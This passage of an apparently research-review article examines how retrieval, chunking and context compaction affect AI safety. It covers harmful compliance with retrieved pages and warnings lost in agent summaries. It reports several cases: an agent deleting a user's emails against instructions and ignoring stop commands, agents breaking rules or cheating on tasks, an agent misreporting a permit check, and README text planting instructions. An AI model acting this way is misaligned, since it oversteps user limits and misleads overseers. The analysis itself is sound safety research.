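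In a follow-up study, *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) show that models can produce harmful answers without fetching a page. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but 64.5% of its answers to the rest were harmful. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, also answer from memory when a search tool withholds results. That experiment measured invented answers, not compliance with harmful requests.

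### Separating the topic from the answer

If the topic alone activates harmful knowledge, documents on the question's topic should make a model less safe even when they lack the answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested this with 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles can answer. Five open models received the questions with no documents, a set of documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random documents on harmless subjects. The table shows how often the models gave the specific harmful answer.

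| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

By far the largest increase came from documents that contained the answer. Documents on the same topic made three of the models less likely to give it and the other two only slightly more likely.

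An answer can be harmful without matching the expected one, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers vote on each response. By this measure, on-topic documents clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only for Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4's rate rose slightly from a very low level, and the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents. One model refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents, but with on-topic documents it noted that they did not contain the information and then described what to do anyway.

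These results agree with AgentREVEAL's on the three models both studies tested: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen became clearly more harmful in both studies, while neither found a reliable increase for Gemma or Llama. Most of the apparent contradiction between the studies may therefore come from their choice of models. AgentREVEAL's average depends heavily on Qwen, and it tested the topic-activation explanation only on Qwen. Topic activation probably happens in some models, but the evidence doesn't show that it is a general property of retrieval.

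Random documents produced the safest answers, partly because models often replied that the documents did not contain the information. Such refusals offer little protection, since they may disappear once the system retrieves a relevant document. They could also have lowered AgentREVEAL's off-topic scores, because the agent had to answer from the page. But in another AgentREVEAL test, six models fetched an article about bicycles and then received a harmful request that did not mention the article. Their average score was 1.74, close to their average of 1.80 without retrieval. So an irrelevant page seems to leave a model's behavior roughly unchanged even when the model has no reason to reply that information is missing.

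### The effect of fetching the page

Part of the Safe Source Paradox may come from how the agent obtained the page. When the researchers had the agent fetch the same pages in response to a harmless instruction, and made the harmful request only afterwards, the average over all stances fell from 2.66 to 2.44. They suggest that a model that has already acted on a harmful request is less likely to refuse it. They describe the rise in harmfulness as a sum:

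```
rise = α + β × B + γ × s
```

Here α is the effect of a relevant page that opposes the request. *B* is 1 if the agent fetches the page in response to the harmful request and 0 if it already has the page. The stance *s* runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for a page that supplies everything. The averages give β = 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22 and γ = 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. For an opposing page fetched on request, *B* = 1 and *s* = 0, so α + β = 0.45 and α = 0.23. If the timing of the fetch matters equally for every stance, it accounts for 0.22 of the 0.45, or about half of the paradox.

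Tool use may also have contributed to the rise, but it cannot explain it alone. The models had no tools in the condition without a page, and *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of tool descriptions can weaken refusals by itself. But the agents with off-topic pages had the same tool and scored only 1.72.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) offer a broader explanation in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. In their tests, retrieving a single document reduced refusals, and retrieving more documents or more accurate ones made little further difference. They suggest that an instruction to retrieve and answer makes a model treat the request as a task to complete instead of judging whether it is safe. On its own, this doesn't explain why irrelevant pages had so little effect in the two later studies. The effect may require both a relevant page and an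 instruction to use it.

The models tested are also old. Most of AgentREVEAL's open models date from 2024, and neither it nor RAG-Safety-Bench tested the leading models of late 2026. The closed models refused most requests even with an opposing page, and newer ones may do better still. However, *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 recent models and agents on hazardous scientific questions, and agents that carry out long research tasks scored 32.3% higher on harm than standard models. These agents also plan and combine many sources, so the difference doesn't show whether they took the harmful material from web pages or from their own knowledge.

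### Context for harmful and ordinary requests

AgentREVEAL gives some reason to doubt that preserving context makes answers safer. The agents that received opposing pages had the warnings in their prompts, and a discourse parser could only have labeled an opposition that was already plain. The researchers also tested shortened pages with six of the models. Compared with no retrieval, full pages of all stances raised the average score by 0.92, 400-word summaries that preserved each page's stance raised it by 0.58, and the five chunks that best matched the request raised it by 0.88. Chunking can separate a warning from the text it governs, so if lost warnings were the main cause of harm, chunks should have produced worse answers than full pages, but the scores were almost the same. The comparison is rough, because five chunks of 512 tokens can contain most of a short page and the averages include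 pages with no warnings to lose.

AgentREVEAL scored whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether they represented their sources accurately, so its results don't refute discourse methods for ordinary requests, where the qualifier is part of the correct answer. But if a user asks for a bomb threat, no qualifier from a page about evacuating a building would make the answer safe.

The closest evidence on ordinary requests comes from Yu and colleagues, who also gave 250 harmless prompts to Llama 3.2. The model scored 4.39 out of 5 for safety without retrieval and 4.45 with web search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that retrieval doesn't make models generally less safe. But the test did not check whether answers kept the conditions and warnings in their sources, so it provides little evidence about advice taken out of context.

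When a request is harmful, preserving context better cannot remove dangerous details that didn't come from the source. If the source does contain them, an accurate answer can itself be harmful. When RAG-Safety-Bench included the answer among the documents, models gave that answer for between 41% and 91% of the harmful questions. A visible warning or a collection of cautious sources therefore can't substitute for the model's own refusal.

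Checking the request works better than checking the page. In AgentREVEAL, Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests when it read them alone, but only 86.1% when it read each one with a page. It still flagged 35.0% of the pairs when a neutral request to summarize the page replaced the harmful one. Blocking those pages by topic would keep many useful ones from ordinary users. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless question because the retriever has also returned harmful text.

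Training can also reduce harmful answers. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a method that rewards search agents for safe queries as well as safe and useful answers. Agents trained this way produced over 90% fewer harmful outputs than agents trained only to be useful, and they answered ordinary questions about as well. The experiment covered only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a warning. AgentREVEAL's opposing pages led to less harmful answers than its most helpful pages (2.25 against 2.91), so the warnings may have offered some protection. But the researchers had to use different pages for each stance, and those pages also differed in length, website and, by definition, how much harmful material they supplied. The masking test removed the topic and kept the warnings. The reverse test would give a model the same page with and without its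 warnings and compare its answers to harmful and ordinary requests. If removing the warnings made the answers more harmful, the warnings would be reducing harm, even on a page that raises it overall.

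## Agents that act on, shorten and pass on what they read

An agent can act on retrieved text before a person has read it. It may also read a warning early in a task, summarize its notes several times, and take the dangerous step hours later, when the warning is no longer in its prompt. An agent could use a discourse relation to recognize that a command is a bad example, but only if every later summary keeps the relation. In recent experiments, summaries tended to drop limits more often than facts.

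### A command shown as a mistake

Suppose the guide to an invented database tool, storectl, contains this section:

```
Commands that have destroyed live data
    storectl purge --all
    storectl rebuild --force
To free disk space, use storectl purge --expired.
```

A company asks an agent to free space on a full server. The retriever returns a chunk that leaves out the passage's heading and last line. The first command in the chunk fits the request, so the agent runs it and deletes the company's data.

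The missing link is the same as on the seizure page, where a heading governed the items below it. A written answer can state both the advice and its limit, but a command can't, so the agent has to turn the qualifier into different behavior. It must not run a prohibited command, and it must check the backup before running one that is allowed "only if last night's backup succeeded". An agent could repeat that condition correctly in its notes and still skip the check.

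Insecure code raises a similar problem. Security guides often print a vulnerable function next to the corrected one, and the two may look almost identical. If a project's tests check only whether the code works, both will pass, and an agent that copies the vulnerable one will get no error message.

A search in December 2026 found no published test in which an agent ran a command that documentation had presented as a bad example. The closest evidence concerns commands that used to be correct. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a coding agent working on a project called pyflow. The project's instruction file for agents listed a command for running one group of tests, but the file still gave the tests' old location after they moved to another folder in July 2026. The agent ran the command, which executed no tests. In cases like this, the agent typically notices the error, recovers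 and still delivers a correct fix. But that recovery depends on the command producing an error, and `storectl purge --all` would run without one.

The software around the model can also change the role of a sentence. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages", which may only record how the code looked when someone wrote the line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inserts the project's instruction file near the start of the conversation with a notice that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". OpenAI's Codex CLI wraps the file in a tag that marks it as instructions. Both tools therefore present an old description as an order. If a maintainer listed dangerous commands in such a file, the notice would also apply to the list, and only the heading would indicate that the model should make an exception.

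### Testing models on manufacturers' limits

An agent that has the right limit must also apply it correctly. Yang, Wang and Liu (2026) tested this in *BoardSafety* for development boards, which are small circuit boards for building and trying out electronics. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to extract 490 rules from 30 manufacturers' documents covering 53 boards. Each rule's record contains the limit in a standard form, its source, and a grade for how much the document stated and how much the model inferred. All but three also include the supporting passage. Two reviewers checked 59 records against the documents and corrected four.

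The researchers used these rules to build 298 scenarios, each with a board and a proposed operation. In one pair of scenarios, someone connects a 9-volt supply to the same pin on two different boards. This is safe for the first board, which accepts 6 to 16 volts, but not for the second, which accepts at most 5.5. Gemma-3-12B called both operations safe, although its prompt contained the rules for both boards.

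Six open models had to judge each operation as safe, unsafe or impossible to decide from the information given. In some tests they had to name the rule and the deciding quantity, compare them and then state a conclusion.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Board name and scenario | 40.8% |
| Board name and scenario, with reasoning steps required | 45.4% |
| The board's rules as well | 51.4% |
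| The board's rules as well, with reasoning steps required | 55.7% |

The best single result was 69.1%, while calling every operation unsafe would have scored 48.3%. With both the rules and the steps, the models still called 24.7% of unsafe operations safe, down from 66.3% with neither. They also wrongly rejected 48.2% of safe operations, up from 35.4%, so some of the improvement may just come from greater caution.

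In 41 scenarios, the researchers left out the quantity that decided the answer. Even with the rules and the reasoning steps, no model recognized more than 19.5% of these cases. This is a serious weakness for an agent, which would measure the voltage or ask the user only if it noticed that the value was missing. A language model also judged 216 of the models' explanations and found that only 29 used the right rule and quantity, compared them properly and reached the right conclusion.

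The models tested had at most 12 billion parameters, and leading models would probably do better. BoardSafety also includes the rules in the prompt, so it doesn't test whether a retriever would find them, and the models give verdicts instead of taking actions. The researchers built the scenarios from limits such as maximum voltages and prohibited connections, not from procedural requirements, which they classed separately. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how models handle instructions like "wait until the pressure gauge reads zero".

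### What summaries leave out

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software around it usually asks a model to summarize the work so far, deletes the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, had deleted emails from her inbox without her approval. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent then "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Fortune (2026) quotes her description of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". The AI Incident Database's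 *Incident 1542* adds that the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop. The loss of the original instruction can't fully explain why it carried on, because the commands to stop were new.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and 28 of those ended in deletions, compared with 2 of the 25 in which it survived. When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The wording of the summaries may be one reason, since the summary in the published example turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails.

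In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same pattern with workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their prompts, but they broke rules in 30% of trials after their context was summarized once. In a check on five of the models, they never broke a rule that remained in the summary and broke 38% of those that didn't. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when working from its own summary and 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

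These experiments mostly used rules from a user or an employer rather than warnings in a retrieved document, but Chen also delivered the same rule through different channels. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 33 points when it arrived as the output of a tool, which is how an agent receives a web page. It had no effect when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software kept out of the summary.

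Summaries lose some kinds of information more than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a summarizing model keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a prohibition. It can also rediscover many requirements by reading its own files, whereas nothing in the files may show that a user wanted one folder left untouched. By contrast, the agent could recover a warning on a web page by opening the page again, but after losing the warning it has no particular reason to do so.

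### Ten summaries in a row

If each of *n* handovers independently keeps a warning with probability *p*, and nobody restores it once it is lost, the warning survives all of them with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.95 and ten handovers, this is about 0.60. A 95% chance of surviving all ten would require each handover to keep the warning about 99.5% of the time.

Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating and counted how many of the rules each summary still contained.

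| Summary | Rules kept, measured | Rules kept if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1st | 69% | 95% |
| 10th | 36% | 60% |
| 15th | 20% | 46% |
| 30th | 12% | 21% |

The first summary dropped almost a third of the rules, far more than the assumed 5%. From the first summary to the tenth, the losses correspond to keeping about 93% of the remaining rules each time, close to the assumed 95%. This comparison is rough because models that compact more often make up more of the later summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing rules did not cause the cheating that the researchers saw, since it had begun before the first compaction.

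Independence is also a simplification. Suppose half of all warnings are so prominent that every summary keeps them, while the other half survive each summary with probability 0.9. On average, 95% of warnings still survive the first summary, but after ten summaries (1 + 0.9<sup>10</sup>)/2, or about 67%, remain. That is more than in the simple calculation, but only 35% of the less prominent warnings remain.

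The losses multiply because each summary replaces its source. If the software kept the full record and wrote every summary from it, a warning missing from the ninth summary would still have a 95% chance of appearing in the tenth. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested this change with six models that had to pass on rules they had worked out themselves. Summarizing earlier summaries caused most of the loss, and writing each summary from the original record removed it. The same change should help preserve warnings in documents, although the experiment didn't include any.

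Rebuilding the history from the user's messages alone would omit warnings the agent has read, because those are in its tool results. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the agent's side of the conversation, including tool results, every model tested scored 0% on a customer-service task that required tools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to have a small model collect the user's limits in a separate list, which kept over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. But that model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a prohibition in a manual.

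### When a requirement becomes a remark

A warning can stay in a summary but become weaker. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model correctly records that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handover note still mentions the approval, but as a formality that someone can complete later. The next model reports that approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

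Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 simulated tasks in which the first model always recognized the obstacle. When the handover note contained the full original restriction, every restriction survived. Several rounds of compression removed or weakened 97.2% of the restrictions, and the final model chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. The researchers then restored some or all of four items in 64 handover notes and gave the notes to two acting models. The items were a stop label, the unmet requirement, the person who could resolve it, and a safe alternative.

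| Restored to the note | Model recognized the restriction | Forbidden action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Everything except the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Everything except the unmet requirement | 90.6% | 0% |
| All four items | 99.2% | 0% |

In a related test, adding only the stop label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet requirement left them at 73.4%. The acting models needed input that stated what the missing approval meant for their next step. A discourse parser could preserve the link between the action and the approval by labeling "if security has approved it" as a Condition, but the system would still have to check whether the condition was met and stop if it was not.

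The rates of forbidden action are probably higher than a cautious agent's would be, because the acting models were told to treat the note as authoritative and not to treat its caveats as a reason to stop. When the researchers instead told the models to check for visible authorization, forbidden actions fell to 1.6% with the same damaged notes. A safe result therefore doesn't show that the note preserved the warning.

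Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured a similar loss in handovers with restrictions such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well each phrase survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). The restrictions averaged about 0.80 in summaries of any length and 0.57 in summaries of 25 words, while the facts they governed stayed near 1. Vague restrictions such as "use discretion" led to disclosures in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with less than 15% for explicit limits. Most of the restrictions concerned privacy, but a vague warning about a dangerous procedure could fail in the same way.

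One component can also make an uncertain choice that the next treats as settled, which *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calls "confidence laundering". For example, an agent might select a passage without knowing whether it covers the whole subject, then pass it on without mentioning that doubt.

### Acting on a misleading summary

Agents sometimes follow a faulty summary even when the original record is available. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios, 67 of which involved misleading context. In one of these 67, a city office asks an agent to process a building permit. A summary states that the building has passed every inspection, but the source records show that it still needs a second fire-safety inspection. In the published run, the agent opened those records, reported that it had found no discrepancy,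 and gave the permit its final status.

GPT-5.4 judged the agents' behavior unsafe in 77.9% of the runs with misleading context, the highest rate of the 16 types of risk; the average was 47.1%. This is some of the most direct evidence that agents act on text that no longer states its limits. However, a simulated user also pressed the agent to go ahead, so the 77.9% combines the effects of the summary and the pressure. In a sample, human annotators agreed with GPT-5.4 in 78.1% of comparisons and with each other about as often. Over all types of risk, two Claude models behaved unsafely less than 10% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B more than 80%.

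A more accurate summary would remove the cause in this scenario. But the agent in the published run had already read the correct record, so having the right information in the prompt was not enough, as in AgentREVEAL.

### Marking what compression must keep

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, propose a way to protect negations and safety limits from compression. Their system, Context Codec, would break a history into separate records, each for one fact, decision, preference or limit. Applied to the invented database guide, a shortened record might look like this:

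```
type:         safety boundary
subject:      storectl purge --all
allowed:      false
scope:        live servers
evidence:     guide, "Commands that have destroyed live data"
confidence:   0.96
criticality:  5
```

The system ranks the records by importance, writes the most important ones in a compact form, and decodes the result to check that they are still there. If a record concerns safety, the system must keep both the record and the original passage. If the extraction program has low confidence in an important record, the system keeps the whole original message. Trukhina and Vashkelis list the errors to check for, including a lost negation, a hard limit that has become vague, and a limit attached to the wrong object. A discourse parser makes the last error when it attaches a prohibition to one step instead of the whole procedure.

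Trukhina and Vashkelis tested only the compact formats, on five short examples such as a travel plan and a data-cleaning script. They chose 12 to 15 essential items in each, wrote the compressed versions and scored the results themselves. Ordinary prose summaries kept 61% of the items. Their main notation and carefully structured prose both kept 100%, and the prose was slightly shorter on average. They acknowledge that these scores are not independent evidence. They propose, but did not run, a test in which a separate model reconstructs the items without having seen the original. None of the examples was about a dangerous procedure, and Trukhina and Vashkelis consider the method less suitable as a full replacement for the original text in medical or legal work.

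Extraction is the harder problem, because no format can preserve a warning that the program missed. Salle and colleagues' summarization prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist, but the summaries still dropped many of them. Discourse relations could help by marking which spans limit others, but the extractor would then be weak where the parser is, on rare conditions and long-range links. Chen's experiment suggests that protection works once a system has identified a rule. Violations returned to zero when the software copied the rule unchanged into the prompt after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens.

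### Hostile authors

All of these methods assume that the writer is trying to inform the reader. A discourse parser identifies the relations that a text presents, and the writer controls those through headings, connecting words and warnings. A hostile author can present a harmful step as recommended and sound advice as a myth. More accurate parsing wouldn't help, because an accurate parser would reproduce that structure. A system that relies on the structure could then become more confident in the harmful advice.

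An agent also has to decide whose instructions to follow, and it cannot determine this from the structure of a text. "Delete the old files before you continue" could be the main point of a page, with a reason and a condition correctly attached. Those relations show how the sentence functions for the page's readers, but not whether the agent's user wants the files deleted or whether the author has any right to ask.

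According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), anyone who contributes to a software project can change its README, the introductory file that coding agents often read. The paper's proposed system therefore treats the README, the project's instruction file, code comments and command output as untrusted, and keeps a record of each agent's permissions outside the text. Chen reaches a similar conclusion about rules that survive compaction. If a message in the conversation cancels a rule in the operator's name, the model cannot reliably tell whether the operator sent it. Chen therefore argues that genuine changes need a channel that ordinary text cannot imitate.

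Such permissions could also protect against honest mistakes. If the agent in the database example had no permission to delete live data, `storectl purge --all` would fail whether a hostile author had recommended it or a retriever had dropped the heading above it. But an agent whose job includes deleting expired records may need the same access that the command uses, and safety would then depend again on the agent reading the guide correctly.

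## Simpler ways to keep the context, and how they compare

Discourse parsing is worth using only if it preserves qualifiers better than simpler methods do. A developer could instead enlarge the chunks, give the model the whole document, add a description to each chunk, rewrite sentences to stand alone, or check the finished answer against its source. Researchers have compared discourse structure with only a few of these methods on the same data. Discourse structure brought a large gain in one comparison, but in another it helped about as much as a slightly longer excerpt would have.

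### Larger and overlapping chunks

The easiest change is to let neighboring chunks overlap. Suppose each chunk is *L* tokens long and repeats the last *o* tokens of the one before it. If a heading is *d* tokens before a list item, the probability that no chunk contains both is (*d* − *o*)/(*L* − *o*), or zero if *o* is at least *d*. In the earlier example, with 300-token chunks and a heading 60 tokens away, an overlap of 50 tokens lowers the probability from one in five to one in 25 and makes the index about a fifth larger. But even when one chunk contains both, the item may also appear in a second chunk without the heading, and the retriever may return that one. No reasonable overlap is long enough to keep an item in the same chunk as a prohibition ten pages away.

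More elaborate splitting seems to add little. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight splitting methods on 11 collections. Fixed-size chunks with an overlap of about 10% took less than a second to produce, and the top five results contained a correct chunk for 87.7% of questions. A method that splits by meaning took about five minutes and reached 89.4%. When a model wrote answers from the chunks, the answers scored 3.76 out of 5 with fixed-size chunks and 3.86 with chunks split by meaning.

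For most of the collections, a chunk counted as correct if it overlapped the answer, so the Utah list without its heading would have counted as a success. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) covers 36 splitting strategies and includes health and legal texts, but it also tests only retrieval.

### Reading the whole document

If a system gives the model the whole document, no qualifier can be lost before generation starts. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* recommends this for any collection below 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. If many questions concern the same text, the system can store the processed prompt and reuse it, which cuts the cost by up to 90%.

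According to *SCOUT* (2026), leading models accept up to a million tokens and almost always find a single planted sentence. But in a 2024 benchmark that the paper cites, accuracy fell sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information was only implied, and a later benchmark showed failures when an answer required evidence from several places. The heading on the seizure page is explicit and close to the items, so a current model that read the page would probably apply it. A rule in one chapter that limits a step in another is harder to apply.

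Research has not settled whether full reading or retrieval works better in general. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) describes recent conclusions as contradictory, while *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that earlier work found full reading usually more accurate but much more expensive. In a benchmark of 11 models summarized in *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), full reading was better for reasoning and comparison, but retrieval was more reliable for detecting invented content and refusing to answer.

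### Adding context before the search

*Contextual retrieval* keeps the chunks but adds a generated description to each one. In Anthropic's version, the program gives a language model the whole document and one of its chunks. The model writes 50 to 100 tokens that place the chunk within the document, and the program puts this text in front of the chunk before indexing it for embedding and keyword search. For example, a sentence about a company's 3% revenue growth gains the name of the company and the quarter.

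Anthropic measured the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 chunks. Adding descriptions to the embedding index lowered this share from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding a keyword index that also contained the descriptions lowered it to 2.9%, and a reranker lowered it to 1.9%, although keyword search and reranking probably help without descriptions too. Writing the descriptions had a one-time cost of about $1.02 per million document tokens.

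These figures don't show whether the descriptions preserve qualifiers. In its prompt, Anthropic asks for context "for the purposes of improving search retrieval". A description such as "first-aid advice from a university hospital's page on seizures" would make the dangerous list easier to find, but it would leave out "Do not". A developer could change the prompt to request any heading, condition or rejection that applies to the chunk, and pass the description to the generator along with the chunk. This would be informal discourse analysis without a tree, and it could include a qualifier from anywhere in the document. It could not include a correction published elsewhere, because the method works within one document at a time, as *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

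*Late chunking* adds context to the vectors instead of the text. The embedding model first reads the whole document, or as much as fits in its window, and gives every token a vector that reflects the surrounding text. The program then marks the chunk boundaries and averages the token vectors within each chunk.

Late chunking could make the four seizure actions match a question about what not to do, but the generator still receives the chunk's original words, so it would read four bare commands. The method can restore a qualifier from another chunk only by helping the retriever find that chunk, and it may make the chunk harder to find. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested late chunking with four embedding models in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*. It improved searches for the right document in a collection by an average of 2.8% to 6.4%, but it lowered scores for finding the right passage within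 a book by 3.8% to 53.2%. They suggest that chunks from one document become too similar to tell apart. Late chunking is therefore poorly suited to finding an exception elsewhere in a manual, which is a search within one document.

In *Reconstructing Context*, Merola and Singh (2025) found that contextual retrieval preserved meaning better than late chunking but used more computing power. Their contextual version also had a keyword index and a reranker, and they tested it on only 50 queries and about 300 documents. They found no notable difference in the quality of the generated answers, but that test used short passages, which left little surrounding context to add.

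### Rewriting sentences so that they stand alone

A language model can also rewrite a document as short statements that each make sense alone. "Put something in their mouth" could become "During a seizure, do not put anything in the person's mouth." The Utah list would then have the same safer form as the CDC page, and both the retriever and the generator would receive the qualifier.

However, if the rewriting model misinterprets the qualifier, every later answer may repeat the error. The model also usually works on one paragraph at a time, so it can miss a condition in another. Splitting a text into single facts could even separate advice from its condition if the model treats them as two facts.

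Rewriting text as stand-alone statements has performed poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, these statements scored 18% to 22% lower than ordinary paragraphs at finding the right document. They probably lose the surrounding topic, since adding late chunking recovered most of the difference. Śmigielski and colleagues found that rewriting exceeded their 48-hour limit on five of 11 collections and took 15 hours on average for those it completed. Rewriting has a slightly higher published average for answer quality than fixed-size chunks, 3.83 against 3.76, but the two averages cover different collections. On the five collections with scores for both methods, fixed-size chunks averaged 4.32.

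### Checking the finished answer

A system can also compare the answer with its source to look for missing content. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) called omission an outstanding problem and said the only way to check for it was to review the source by hand. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) partly automated this review for medical summaries.

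For each sentence of the source, a language model makes two judgments, five times each. It rates the sentence as essential, relevant or not relevant, and it rates the summary as covering, partly covering or omitting it. Each rating counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, and CARE averages them into an importance score and a coverage score. It flags the sentence for a clinician if

```
importance ≥ τ   and   1 − coverage ≥ γ
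```

Suppose the model rates a sentence about a drug allergy as essential four times and relevant once. It also rates the summary as omitting that sentence four times and partly covering it once. Importance is then 0.9 and coverage is 0.1, so CARE would flag the sentence if both thresholds were 0.8.

To set the thresholds, Bedi and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5, label the true omissions in a sample of documents, with human-written summaries as a guide. CARE tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most sentences, and stops at the first pair for which it cannot show that the average share of missed omissions is at most 15%. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that flags the fewest sentences. The 15% limit holds with 95% confidence if new documents resemble the sample. This guarantee requires at least 19 documents, because the lowest possible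 *p*-value with *n* documents is 0.85<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 0.05 at 19.

This guarantee holds only on average and treats all omissions as equally serious. CARE failed to flag at least one omission in 56% to 94% of long documents, depending on the collection. It also flagged 62% to 72% of the source sentences in the three collections with the longest documents, so a reviewer would have to reread most of the source.

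In a small randomized study, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, 37 of them with CARE. They highlighted 50.4% of omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Including omissions that CARE flagged but the clinician did not highlight raises the second figure to 79.0%. The average review took 11.3 minutes with CARE and 11.4 without. No clinician scored the edited summaries, and an automated check found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE. CARE therefore showed clinicians more of the missing content, but the study does not establish that it made patients' summaries more complete.

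CARE also rates how important a sentence is to a good summary in general, but a qualifier's importance depends on what the draft contains. A warning about aspirin and bleeding disorders may be unnecessary in a summary that never mentions aspirin and essential in one that recommends it. A discourse relation could capture this dependence by marking the warning as a limit on the aspirin advice. A developer using CARE in a RAG system would also have to run it on the full source documents, because checking only the retrieved chunks can't reveal a qualifier that the retriever missed.

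### Answering from extracts alone

*Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) describes a system designed to stop users from manipulating a chatbot. Its highlighter reads the question and the retrieved documents and copies out relevant passages word for word. A second model, the summarizer, receives only those passages, guesses the question, and writes an answer. On two sets of questions, language models judged 95% and 89% of the best version's answers correct, compared with 94% and 86% for standard RAG.

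Copying word for word protects a qualifier inside the extract, but it makes one outside the extract harder to recover. If the highlighter copied the four seizure actions without their heading, the summarizer would probably treat them as an answer to "what should I do?" and present them as advice. Its input would include neither the real question nor the rest of the page, so nothing would reveal the mistake. Google's snippet failed in a similar way, but here a model would also make the result read well. The best version of the highlighter may be especially prone to this error because it answers the question first and then extracts the text needed for that answer, so it may leave out an exception that counts against the answer.

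The system also sets a minimum number of words for each extract. If the minimum is more than two, the highlighter can't copy "Do not" without the list below it. A safer highlighter would expand every extract to include the headings and qualifiers that apply to it, and could use a discourse tree to find them.

Hiding the question from the summarizer has an advantage when the request is harmful. If someone asks for a bomb threat and the retriever finds a page on responding to threats, the summarizer receives passages about responding to threats, without the request. It could still add details from its own knowledge, but this seems less likely. Cherubin and Paverd tested attacks that try to manipulate the system, and assumed that its owner had checked all the documents. The published correctness scores do not measure whether answers kept their conditions and warnings.

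### Comparisons on the same data

One way to judge the small gain from the discourse trees of Chen and colleagues is to ask how much extra plain text would match it. These are the scores on the multiple-choice questions of QuALITY, with OpenAI embeddings:

| Words retrieved | GPT-4.1-mini, chunks | GPT-4.1-mini, tree | DeepSeek-v3, chunks | DeepSeek-v3, tree |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 65.77 | 69.27 | 71.52 | 72.28 |
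| 300 | 69.27 | 72.44 | 75.02 | 76.46 |
| 400 | 71.05 | 73.54 | 76.56 | 77.71 |

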